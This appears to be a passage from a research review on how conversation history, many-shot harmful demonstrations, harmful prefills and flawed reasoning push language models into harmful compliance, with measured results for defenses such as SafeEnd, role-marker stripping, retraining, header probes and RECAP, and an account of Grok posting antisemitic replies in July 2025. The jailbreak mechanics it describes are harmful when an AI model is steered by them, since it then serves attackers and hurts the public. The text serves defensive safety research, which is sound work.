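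Models from the Qwen 3 family tended to follow whichever message came later. All the Qwen models, including the newer Qwen 3.5, usually followed later messages when they conflicted with an operator's opening policy. OpenAI's open models usually followed the operator. In tasks such as choosing a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed an opening policy less often when it came in the real system or developer message than when the same text came in a user message labeled as the operator's policy. The models mentioned the conflict at most 2.9% of the time, by the researchers' count.

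These conflicts were over capitalization and file names, and a model may well give a system message more weight when safety is at stake. But a developer who wanted to copy the defense that worked on Gemini would need to test it on their own model first.

### Mixed demonstrations and harmful requests

Liu and colleagues found that harmful examples hardly affected how Gemini and Grok answered ordinary, unrelated questions when the examples appeared as earlier turns in the conversation, with no instruction to continue them. Dai and Patel presented the mixtures of harmful and harmless demonstrations described in the previous section in the same way, but then made harmful requests. With 64 demonstrations, between a quarter and three quarters of them harmful, Gemma 4 31B complied with 34 to 42 percentage points more of these requests than with no demonstrations. The studies used different models,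 but together they suggest that harmful examples in the conversation history can affect how a model handles similar requests without changing how it behaves in general.

Dai and Patel ruled out the simple lesson that the assistant complies by keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed and changing the harmful share. That left two hypotheses. A model might learn only from the harmful demonstrations, since complying with harmless requests is nothing new, or both kinds might matter in different ways. To decide between them, the researchers fitted a formula in which H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of harmless ones:

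log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ · log(H + 1) + β₂ · log(B + 1)

Harmless demonstrations lower harmful compliance if β₂ is negative, raise it if β₂ is positive, and have no effect if β₂ is zero. The fourth column of the table converts β₂ into the effect of increasing the number of harmless demonstrations from 0 to 32.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds of complying after adding 32 harmless demonstrations | Difference due to order |
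|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | multiplied by 0.54 | about 19 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | multiplied by 0.50 | about 35 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | multiplied by 0.96 | about 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | multiplied by 1.12 | 1 to 2 points |

Harmless demonstrations roughly halved the odds for Llama and Gemma. In these tests, the harmless demonstrations came first and the harmful ones came right before the final request, so the reduction cannot have come from pushing the harmful ones further back.

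The effect also does not seem to depend on what the harmless requests sounded like. Dai and Patel tried general conversation, harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and rewritten versions of the harmful requests that kept the sentence structure but asked, for example, how to build a PC instead of a bomb. The trends were the same for all three, so the effect depended on whether the request in the demonstration was actually harmful.

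The coefficient β₂ also measures how much OLMo changed during training. Before preference training, β₂ was +0.092, so 32 harmless demonstrations raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. After preference training, β₂ was −0.011, which is not distinguishable from zero, and it stayed there through the final stage. Dai and Patel treat this as a change in behavior and leave open whether the model's internal representations also changed.

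The last column of the table shows how order affected compliance. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, compliance was highest when all the harmful ones came at the end, lower when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came at the beginning or in the middle. The beginning and the middle gave nearly the same result, so compliance depended on whether harmful examples were close to the final request. The Bayesian formula from the previous section counts demonstrations regardless of order, so it cannot explain this effect.

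The arrangements had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, even though it was one of the models that recognized their own messages in the tests by Li and colleagues. A model can therefore recognize a turn as its own without tending to repeat what it did there.

### Keeping the format while refusing

Dai and Patel also gave the demonstrations a format that the model could copy. Every demonstrated answer began with "Answer:" in one version and with "Sure I can help with that!" in another. They then looked separately at the replies that complied with the harmful request and those that refused it.

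Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with "Answer:", which shows that useful and harmful following can come apart inside a single reply.

When only a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama copied the neutral format about as often as ever, but its compliance with harmful requests was 10.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. This also suggests that learning from context is not a single quantity that a defense can only turn up or down, because format copying and compliance should then have moved together.

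The cheerful opening is a more complicated case because it is partly formatting but also implies that the model will help. Llama still used it in 51.5% of its refusals, offering to help and then declining. But demonstrations with this opening raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo. In Gemma they lowered it by 19 to 23 points, perhaps because the phrase made the harmful examples easier to recognize as an attack.

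Gemma almost never kept a demonstrated format when it refused (0.1% of refusals or fewer), though it used the cheerful opening in 52.1% of its compliant replies. Dai and Patel interpret this as a refusal that overrides everything the model has picked up from the context. GPT-OSS-20B also dropped the format, since it tends to give a standard refusal. This hardly matters to a person reading the reply, but a program that requires every reply to begin with "Answer:" could process Llama's refusals and might fail on Gemma's.

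Keeping the format doesn't make a model safer. Llama separated format from compliance most clearly, yet it complied with a third of the harmful requests with no demonstrations. GPT-OSS-20B copied nothing when it refused, and it was the most resistant of the four models. A fixed opening is about the easiest thing a model can learn from examples, so the result does not show that harder kinds of in-context learning would persist equally well when a model refuses.

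### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X began posting antisemitic messages. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* for Deutsche Welle, describes xAI's efforts to remove posts that praised Adolf Hitler. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

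According to xAI, an update late on July 7 accidentally added a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said the instruction about tone and context led Grok to prioritize "adhering to prior posts in the thread, including any unsavory posts" over answering responsibly or refusing.

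This resembles continuation framing. The thread supplied hateful content and the instructions asked the model to match it, much like the one combination that produced misaligned replies in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. But this is an interpretation. xAI did not describe the episode in these terms, and its statement includes no rates that would show how much each instruction contributed. The line about giving offense could have done harm even in a polite thread, and Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Also, other people wrote the hateful posts, whereas the demonstrations in the experiments showed an assistant's own answers.

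The cases also differ in who supplied the framing. In the experiments with attacks on Gemini, a user asked the model to continue harmful material and a system message prevented it. In Grok's case, the request to match the thread came from the operator, whose text had the most authority, so following the ranking of roles perfectly would not have protected the model. The instruction was an ordinary one, since most people would want a reply to someone in mourning to reflect the tone of their post, but it made no exception for a thread full of hatred.

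## What is lost when context is removed or counterbalanced?

The simplest remedy for harmful context is to delete it, since a model cannot match the tone of a thread it never reads. Microsoft tried a version of this in February 2023, after people reported behavior by its new Bing search chatbot that Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* calls "odd, even disturbing". Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". After five exchanges, users had to start a new topic with an empty context.

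Microsoft expected its limit of five exchanges per Bing Chat session to affect few people, since most found their answer within five. Yet it soon raised the limit. Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, reports an increase to six exchanges within days, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports an increase to 20 by the end of March. A length limit removes useful history along with harmful history. Someone looking up a fact may not notice, but a programmer would have to explain their naming style again every five exchanges.

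### Cutting the history of real conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured how much history a model needs. They took real conversations between people and chatbots from two public collections. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, then wrote the next reply with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 compared each reply based on a reduced history with the one based on the full history. (Its choices matched those of human annotators at least 90% of the time.)

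| What the model reads besides the new message | Quality of the reply |
|---|---|
| The full history | Baseline |
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each assistant reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the most recent exchange | Often as good |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each assistant reply | Modestly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

Summaries or a single exchange used about an eighth as much context as the full history. Little was lost, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were self-contained, according to a language model's classification. Many others gave enough detail for a model to start over. For example, one user asked for a way to organize storage drives and then sent a numbered list of corrections. A model could write a new plan from the request and the corrections without seeing its old one. Summaries also made replies about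 25% shorter, since models that could see their full earlier replies tended to rehash them.

In another conversation, though, a user asked for citations and later wrote that "the second one" was not working. The model can't tell what that message refers to without the reply that listed the citations. A comparison averaged over many turns can look good even if the model fails completely on the few turns like this one.

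Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide, turn by turn, whether to keep the assistant's earlier replies. It preserved over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens. This saves far fewer tokens than the summaries did, but the classifier can keep the replies when a user refers to them.

### Context pollution

Deleting a model's earlier replies can also improve the next one. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, invented facts and habits of style that spread from earlier replies to later ones.

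Their main example involves UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for plotting complex data in two dimensions. A user asked for code that used UMAP and, three turns later, wrote "use t-SNE instead." The user wanted to switch methods and keep most things the same. With its earlier code in the context, the model also kept a setting for measuring distance that had worked with UMAP but caused a bug in the new code. Without the earlier reply, it wrote correct code.

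To find out how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It flagged 104 (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had kept the content or style of an earlier reply after the user asked for something else.

Long contexts can make models perform worse for reasons other than pollution, so Huang and colleagues ran a control on the 96 flagged cases of the three most common kinds. They replaced every earlier assistant reply with unrelated text of the same length, such as passages from Wikipedia. Claude then detected no pollution in any of the 96. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because unrelated text contains no error for the model to carry over, and some of the 96 errors would presumably have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original history.

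In one of these trials, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. It had not written that text, but the text was in assistant messages and the model treated it as its own.

### When the next turn depends on an earlier reply

Whether removing context helps or hurts depends largely on where the needed information is. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) calls a turn self-contained if the user's messages are enough to answer it, and referential if the answer depends on something only the assistant's messages contain.

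One of its tests, which Laban and colleagues devised, splits a question into pieces and reveals one per turn. Early replies tend to include guesses about the missing pieces. On 107 database questions split this way, GPT-5.4 mini answered 56.1% correctly with the full history and 69.2% without its earlier replies.

In another test, a customer-service agent diagnoses faults for a phone company by running checks with software tools. Three models scored between 68.4% and 78.9% with the full history, but all three scored zero when the assistant's messages were deleted. Deleting the messages also removed the check results, so the agent repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps.

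The same deletion therefore added 13 points in one setting and caused total failure in the other. When a history is harmful, deleting the turn that contains the model's error may also delete the only record of information needed next.

Summaries worked well in the real conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, but summaries written to preserve content faithfully did not help on the split database questions. Accuracy was 53.3% with one summarizing step per turn and 47.7% with two. None of 340 summaries flagged an error by the assistant. The two findings are compatible because most replies in ordinary conversations contain no serious error, so summarizing them mainly removes clutter, whereas a faithful summary of a reply that contains a wrong guess keeps the guess.

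*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a more careful way to edit the history. A separate model first reads only the user's messages and describes what the user wants. It then checks the assistant's work against that description, and software replaces the history with the description and the work that passed. This raised accuracy on the database questions to 75.7%. On the phone company's faults, no version of the method did better than keeping the full history.

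The separate model also had to work out the request without seeing the assistant's replies. When it could see them, accuracy on a set of hard math problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% the assistant reached without help. An instruction to rely only on what the user had said did not restore the lost accuracy. These figures come from single trials, but they matter for any plan to have a model judge its own context, because the model doing the checking can pick up the error it is supposed to find.

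Even this method was not very selective. It removed 97.6% of the false statements researchers planted in conversations, but also discarded nearly everything else the assistant had written. The benefit came from rebuilding the request rather than from separating good passages from bad ones.

### Stripping role markers and retraining

A company can also delete much less than this, such as only the role markers in a user's message. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on their small Llama model by replacing the real markers with made-up labels, because users can still imitate a conversation with such labels.

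When the model had seen 48 demonstrations of harmful answers with the real markers, the two judges rated 54% and 56% of its replies appropriate. With the made-up labels, both rated 99% appropriate. Stripping the markers helped less against insults, raising the share from 3% or 4% to 27% according to one judge and 46% according to the other. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a small model resists partly because it cannot understand unfamiliar labels. If so, the filter would help larger models less.

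Ackerman and Panickssery's retraining used about 4,000 examples. Some contained a long run of harmful or insulting replies, half with real markers and half with made-up ones, and ended with a reply that broke the pattern. The others were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles. Earlier training of this sort had changed only the intercept of the power law. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the change they found in the slope to the examples with made-up markers.

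The table gives the slope for four sets of demonstrations. Each slope is the change in the logarithm of the average per-token −log P when the number of demonstrations doubles. A negative slope means harmful answers become more probable as demonstrations are added.

| Demonstrations | Markers stripped | Retrained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, from the source used in training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
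| Insults, from the source used in training | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |
| Harmful answers, first new source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful answers, second new source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

For three of the sets, retraining removed the downward slope, so more demonstrations no longer made harmful answers more probable. This held for both new sources, which suggests that the model learned more than its training examples. For the remaining set, the slope was half as steep but still negative, so the protection should eventually fail as demonstrations are added.

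Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures on this set begin when the average falls to about 1.0. The retrained model would reach that point at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times as much text as it can read but only about 3% of a one-million-token window. The figure of 256 comes from extending a line fitted to at most 48 demonstrations, and the uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of roughly 240 to 480 demonstrations.

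The retrained model's steady accuracy on the even-and-odd puzzle is limited evidence that it can still learn in context. The researchers had put number puzzles in the training data to preserve that ability, so this test resembles the training more than most tasks a user might teach. The drop in over-refusal is more convincing because it was significant on 200 harmless requests with alarming content, and the model still refused truly harmful requests at least as often.

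They also tried training the model to predict the harmful replies inside the demonstrations, to help it distinguish real turns from imitation ones. This flattened the slopes very well, and the other tests looked good, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the harmful behavior.

### One refusal after the question

A defender can counteract harmful demonstrations without removing them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SafeEnd. Without changing the model's weights, SafeEnd adds one fixed exchange after the user's question, in which someone asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines.

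The defense reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 2.8% across four kinds of attack and two sets of requests, although the eight rates in the paper's table average 2.3%. Some of the attacks escalate over several turns. On GPT-4o, the defense cut the success rate of one of these from 100% to 0% on one of the two request sets.

The side effects were small. Accuracy on grade-school math fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and scores on long documents fell by less than half a point. Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 9.0%, whereas a defense that retrained the model raised the refusal rate to 28.0%.

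The refusal's effect depended heavily on where it was placed. On one of the two request sets, Llama complied with 63.5% of requests after harmful demonstrations and no defense. The same refusal lowered this to 58.0% when placed at the start of the context, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end.

Chen and colleagues explain the method by treating harmful context as temporary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training in which each example changes the weights by a small step that makes its answer more probable. On their account, harmful demonstrations have much the same effect as such steps, but only while they remain in the context. A refusal then adds a step in the opposite direction.

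They first observed that activations shift as demonstrations accumulate. As they went from one harmful demonstration to 16, the activations for a fixed harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests toward the region typical of harmless ones. They describe the shift with this formula:

change in Z(x) ≈ −(η/N) · [∇Z(x)·∇L₁ + … + ∇Z(x)·∇L_N]

Z(x) is the activations for the user's question x, and N is the number of demonstrations. L₁ measures how improbable the first harmful answer is under the model, L₂ measures the same for the second, and so on. ∇ marks a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a quantity changes with the weights, and η sets the size of the training step.

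The formula is a first-order approximation, so it keeps only the part of the change that is proportional to the step. This is accurate for small steps, but the change of interest is large enough to turn a refusal into compliance. The derivation also defines the new activations as those the model would have after a training step. It therefore shows what a training step would do, and relies on earlier theoretical work for the claim that reading examples amounts to taking such a step.

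Dividing by N is also a problem because it turns the sum into an average, and the average effect of 32 similar demonstrations is about the same as the effect of one. Unless η grows with N, the formula does not predict that more demonstrations have more effect, which is the main thing the theory is supposed to explain.

The account fits the defense even less well. Chen and colleagues write that the added refusal pulls the activations for the user's question back toward the region that triggers refusal. But in models such as Llama and Qwen, the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The refusal comes after the question, so it cannot change the question's activations, only those of later tokens, including the reply.

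Adding up steps also can't easily explain why placement matters, because a sum is the same in any order. The theory allows that attention might give later text more weight, but the weighting would then explain the result, and the comparison with training would add little.

A simpler explanation is that models respond most strongly to the examples closest to the reply, as Dai and Patel found when they changed the order of harmful and harmless demonstrations. SafeEnd puts a refusal immediately before the model's reply. The number of examples seems to matter less, since a rival defense that inserts ten safety examples into the prompt lowered the 63.5% only to 55.0%.

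The model solved the math problems, so it does not merely repeat the refusal. It apparently still responds to the user's question, and the nearby refusal mostly affects questions it already has some tendency to refuse. Like the checks that software can insert during a reply, SafeEnd draws on existing refusal training.

The defense could work well even if the theory behind it is wrong, so the measurements matter more, but they have some weaknesses. Chen and colleagues used an automated classifier to identify harmful replies, and they leave tests against more adaptive attackers to future work. The reported results for Qwen2.5 7B without the defense are also inconsistent, with a compliance rate of 39.5% attributed to 32 demonstrations in one place and to 256 in another. This hardly affects the large drop that SafeEnd produced, but it makes the results less reliable as evidence of how compliance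 grows with the number of demonstrations.

### Adding safe examples only when needed

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, reach a similar defense from the Bayesian account. They reject limiting the number of demonstrations because it would undermine in-context learning. Instead, they add demonstrations of safe behavior, which should count as evidence against harmful compliance.

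Safe demonstrations help, but each one seems to have little effect. After two harmful demonstrations in earlier turns, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, complied with 28.8% of harmful requests. With six safe demonstrations added, it complied with 24.6%.

Adding eight safe demonstrations to every prompt lowered the same model's average score on ordinary benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.3. This drop would affect all users, although only a few conversations contain harmful demonstrations. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues therefore use a separate detector to estimate the risk of each prompt. Their system leaves low-risk prompts unchanged, adds safe demonstrations to uncertain ones and can refuse the riskiest.

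With this detector, the benchmark score was 71.5. Harmful compliance after text demonstrations fell from 53.1% to 24.4%, compared with 36.5% when every prompt received safe demonstrations. Some of that improvement may come from the outright refusals rather than the added evidence. The defense is partial, since about a quarter of harmful requests still succeeded.

### Limiting the loss from bad context

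A developer might also accept some influence from bad context and try to limit the damage. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use the model's performance with no context as a baseline. Their method builds on Halawi and colleagues' finding that wrong demonstrations do most of their damage in a model's later layers. The model answers from an intermediate layer as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. If no layer is confident enough, it discards the context and answers from the question alone.

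The researchers choose the threshold on sample data so that, with high confidence:

average of (error with context − error without context) ≤ ε

The developer sets ε, the largest acceptable average loss. The method stayed within this limit on eight classification tasks and one test of short-answer questions about a passage. On that test, the model answered from the question alone for 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones.

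Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the average. If nine contexts out of ten each lower the chance of an error by 10 points and the tenth raises it by 90, the average change is zero and the guarantee holds, but the tenth user is very likely to get a wrong answer. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the sample data, and someone who writes a context to cause harm has good reason to make it different.

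Performance without context is a better baseline for some tasks than for others. It is a sensible minimum for classifying tweets, which a model can do without any examples. A guarantee of doing no worse than this baseline is worthless for summarizing a contract, because the model cannot summarize a contract it has not read.

### Training a model to discount its own guesses

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the context in place and trains the model to depend less on its earlier replies. A fixed copy of the model, the teacher, reads a complete math problem. A second copy, the student, receives the same problem in pieces over several turns, with its own premature replies in between.

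Once the student has all the pieces, it writes an answer. At each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's, given the same partial answer. The teacher has the same information about the problem, but its context leaves out the premature replies.

Training on about 6,000 such conversations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on split math problems from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.2%. Its average score on other kinds of split task, such as writing code, rose from 36.9 to 49.8 even though the training included only math. A smaller Qwen model improved by only 1.7 points on split math problems.

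In a more direct test of pollution, the researchers put a wrong solution in an earlier assistant message, next to the complete problem. The original model's accuracy fell to 33.0%, while the retrained model's was 89.3%. When the wrong answer came as a hint from the user, the original model scored 63.1% and the retrained model scored 88.3%.

In all the training conversations, the user's messages contained everything the student needed. A model could therefore learn that its earlier replies never add anything, which would be wrong for the phone company's agent. Lin and colleagues ran one narrow check in which the model needed information from an earlier reply, and accuracy held up, but they leave open whether the model can tell helpful replies from misleading ones in natural conversations.

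### What the utility tests miss

A good result on a utility test shows only that a defense preserved the ability the test measures. Math and science exams mainly test knowledge and reasoning. They can show that a model can still solve equations with SafeEnd, but they give little evidence about whether a user can still teach it an unfamiliar task. The even-and-odd puzzle tests learning from examples, but its examples contain nothing that would trigger a safety mechanism. Over-refusal tests use sensitive wording, but their prompts are usually single questions with no examples to learn from.

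None of these tests combines a sensitive subject with examples that the user legitimately wants the model to follow. The moderator who needs harmful answers sorted is one such user, and so is a nurse at a poison-control center who pastes in ten case notes and wants the eleventh in the same format. A defense could do well on every test above and still fail both users.

There is reason to expect some failures of this kind. SafeEnd would put a refusal right after the moderator's request. The detector that Zhang, Mistry and colleagues use might rate the moderator's prompt as high-risk, and the software could then refuse before the request reached the model. Ackerman and Panickssery's retrained model learned to break a pattern of harmful answers and might also stop following the nurse's format. These are guesses, but the existing utility scores do not rule them out.

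Wynn and colleagues come closest to such a test, because in one of their tasks a model reads labeled examples and then detects hateful tweets. But the harmful contexts in that task contain wrong labels, and the model only has to choose a label.

A better test would keep the same twenty harmful answers in the context and change only the final request, asking the model either to sort a new answer or to write one. It would also vary the number of sorted examples. If the defended model sorts no better after twenty examples than after two, while an undefended model keeps improving, the defense has reduced the model's ability to learn from the moderator.

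## Why does a model continue its own harmful answer?

A reply becomes part of the context as the model writes it, so a harmful first sentence can affect the second much as a harmful demonstration would. Editing the conversation history before the model replies cannot prevent this, because the harmful sentence does not exist yet.

A developer can also write the beginning of the model's reply, called a prefill, and the model continues it as if it had written it. For example, a developer whose program needs structured data can start the reply with an opening bracket, and the model will usually fill in the data without a greeting or explanation. But someone can instead start the reply with the first line of a harmful answer.

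### Refusals at the first words

Qi and colleagues described the underlying weakness, which researchers call shallow alignment, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). In typical refusal training, the model sees a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal. It rarely sees an assistant write half of a harmful answer and then stop. Training therefore has little effect on what the model does partway through such an answer. There, the model still follows the pattern it learned in pretraining, where a text that starts giving instructions usually finishes them.

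Ordinary safety tests can easily miss it. Leaving aside replies that turn harmful later on, the chance of a harmful reply is a product of two factors:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful start) · P(no recovery, given a harmful start)

Suppose one model starts a harmful answer 1% of the time and never recovers, while another starts one 10% of the time but recovers in 90% of those cases. Both have a harmful-compliance rate of 1%. A harmful prefill guarantees the harmful start, so the rates rise to 100% for the first model and 10% for the second.

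Most models behave like the first one. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusals on one set of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open models.

To fix this, Qi and colleagues proposed training models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This helps after short prefills, but the protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Further training can also erode it. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a model for just 50 more steps on harmless instructions, its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

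To test longer prefills, the researchers needed long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely produce. They fine-tuned an OpenAI model until it complied with every harmful request, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of those answers as prefills. They then looked for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" in the tested model's next 50 tokens. A model that stopped complying without such a phrase, or only after those 50 tokens, would count as a failure, so the lowest refusal rates may be slightly too low.

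### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that relies on the assistant header, the tokens that come just before a reply. At regular intervals, software copies the conversation and the reply so far, and adds a new header to the copy. It then checks the model's reaction in one of two ways.

One, as mentioned earlier, is to look for a refusal in a short continuation. The other, which is faster, is to read the activations at the header without generating anything. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, turns them into a probability:

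P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and w contains a weight for each. The researchers fit w and the constant b once, on labeled examples, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. If the probability is too high, the software stops the reply.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, as ranges over four sets of harmful requests. The last column shows how often each defense refused or flagged the harmless requests in XSTest that sound alarming.

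| Defense | Refused or stopped after 500 harmful tokens | XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Deeper refusal training | 47.0% to 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 95.0% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Fresh header, short continuation | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Fresh header, linear probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

For the three checks, the last column counts only what the check flagged, so the probe's 0.4% does not mean that it lowered Gemma's over-refusal from 14.0%. Users would still see the refusals that Gemma produces without any defense, plus the few that the probe adds. On ordinary exams the probe flagged almost nothing, with a maximum of 1.8% on a set of reasoning problems.

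The short continuation also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model. The model refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with the fresh header it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The probe was not an option here because it needs the model's activations, which companies such as Anthropic do not share with outside developers.

A small DeepSeek model often failed to refuse after the fresh header, yet the probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies. The model's activations differed between harmful and harmless text, but its training had not connected this difference to refusal. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognize harm.

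### Harmful text as evidence

Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, sampling each reply every 25 tokens up to 500. At the start of a reply, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the reply got longer, the activations at an inserted header separated more clearly, while those at the last token of the reply became harder to tell apart. Classifiers that used the header correctly classified more than 99.5% of conversations held back from training.

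Harmful text in a model's answer makes more harmful text likely while the model continues the same message, but it also makes the kind of request more obvious. A fresh header removes most of the first effect and keeps the second, because it returns the model to the position where it learned to refuse, with the whole harmful answer now in its context. Deleting the harmful text would also remove the first effect, but the model would lose evidence of what kind of request it is answering.

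It also resembles the difference between demonstrations and documents. An unfinished reply prompts the model to continue, as an empty slot after a list of demonstrations does. If a new header follows the same words, they become an earlier answer that the model can react to. This is only an interpretation, but it would explain why a few tokens that contain no instruction can have such a large effect.

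The growing signal also helps against disguised requests. A request may look harmless enough to get past the model at first, but the answer must contain the harmful material to be useful to an attacker. Against four kinds of disguised or specially optimized prompts, checking with the probe every 25 tokens cut Gemma's harmful-compliance rate from more than 50% on average to 2%. Deeper refusal training did not help against one of these attacks; the rate was 94%, compared with 92% for the original model.

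The probe might have learned to recognize the style of its training conversations rather than harm itself. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the researchers trained it on one pair of collections and tested it on many others. After the underlying model was trained for another 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped more than 99% of replies that began with 100 harmful tokens.

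Each check also takes only about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is, because the software reuses computations the model has already done. A separate guard model took nearly half a second to read a 10,000-token reply.

The method has drawbacks that these numbers don't measure. It detects harm only after the model has written some, so a user who sees the reply as it appears may read part of a harmful answer before the software stops it. A company could hold back the text between checks, but replies would then arrive in bursts. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the check off.

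The harmless tests were also mostly exam questions and short requests, so they provide little evidence of how the probe would handle a moderator's assistant that copies harmful answers into a table to sort them. The assistant's reply would contain harmful text for a legitimate reason, but the probe might treat it as a harmful answer in progress.

Finally, stopping a reply is fine when it contains instructions that nobody should have, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave someone's files in a mess. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the header just before an agent acts. Another approach is to train the model to notice the problem and continue in a better direction.

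### Flawed reasoning that models continue

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives them a chance to catch their mistakes, but they also tend to continue whatever reasoning is already in the text. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how strong this tendency is by taking the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about a harmful request and making another model continue from there.

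The models were open models trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, gave safe answers to 72.2% of harmful requests on its own, but only 35.1% when it had to continue the reasoning of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest model improved from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued the largest model's reasoning.

The same thing happened on a set of competition-style math problems. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it started from the largest model's reasoning, while the largest model's fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it started from the smallest's. As with demonstrations, whether continuing earlier text helps or hurts depends on how good that text is. A remedy that made models distrust all earlier reasoning would therefore lose the benefit of building on good reasoning.

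### RECAP

Peng and colleagues propose RECAP, a training method that starts the model from flawed reasoning and rewards it for recovering. A weakly aligned model writes reasoning that heads toward complying with harmful requests, and an overcautious model writes reasoning that heads toward refusing harmless ones. Simply becoming more suspicious would not earn the model high rewards, since it has to overrule bad reasons for refusing as well as for complying.

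The training itself is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and those with higher rewards become more probable. From each start, the model writes 16 continuations, and other models score the final answers for safety or helpfulness. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on how each score compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

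If four of the 16 recovered and earned a reward of 1 while the others earned 0, the average reward would be 0.25. Each recovery would have an advantage of about +1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The method discards cases where all 16 fail, because there is no difference in reward to learn from.

Only the tokens after the flawed start count in the training, so the model is never rewarded for producing the flawed reasoning. The opposite concern led Ackerman and Panickssery to abandon one version of their retraining.

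The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems. About half of the harmful and harmless requests came with a flawed start of up to 500 words, and the math problems had none. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. The column for ordinary reinforcement learning shows the same training without flawed starts.

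| Test (higher is better) | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Backtracking | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 84.4% | 99.7% |
| The same, starting from flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 67.5% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers to XSTest requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 91.9% |
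| Accuracy on competition-style math | 81.0% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

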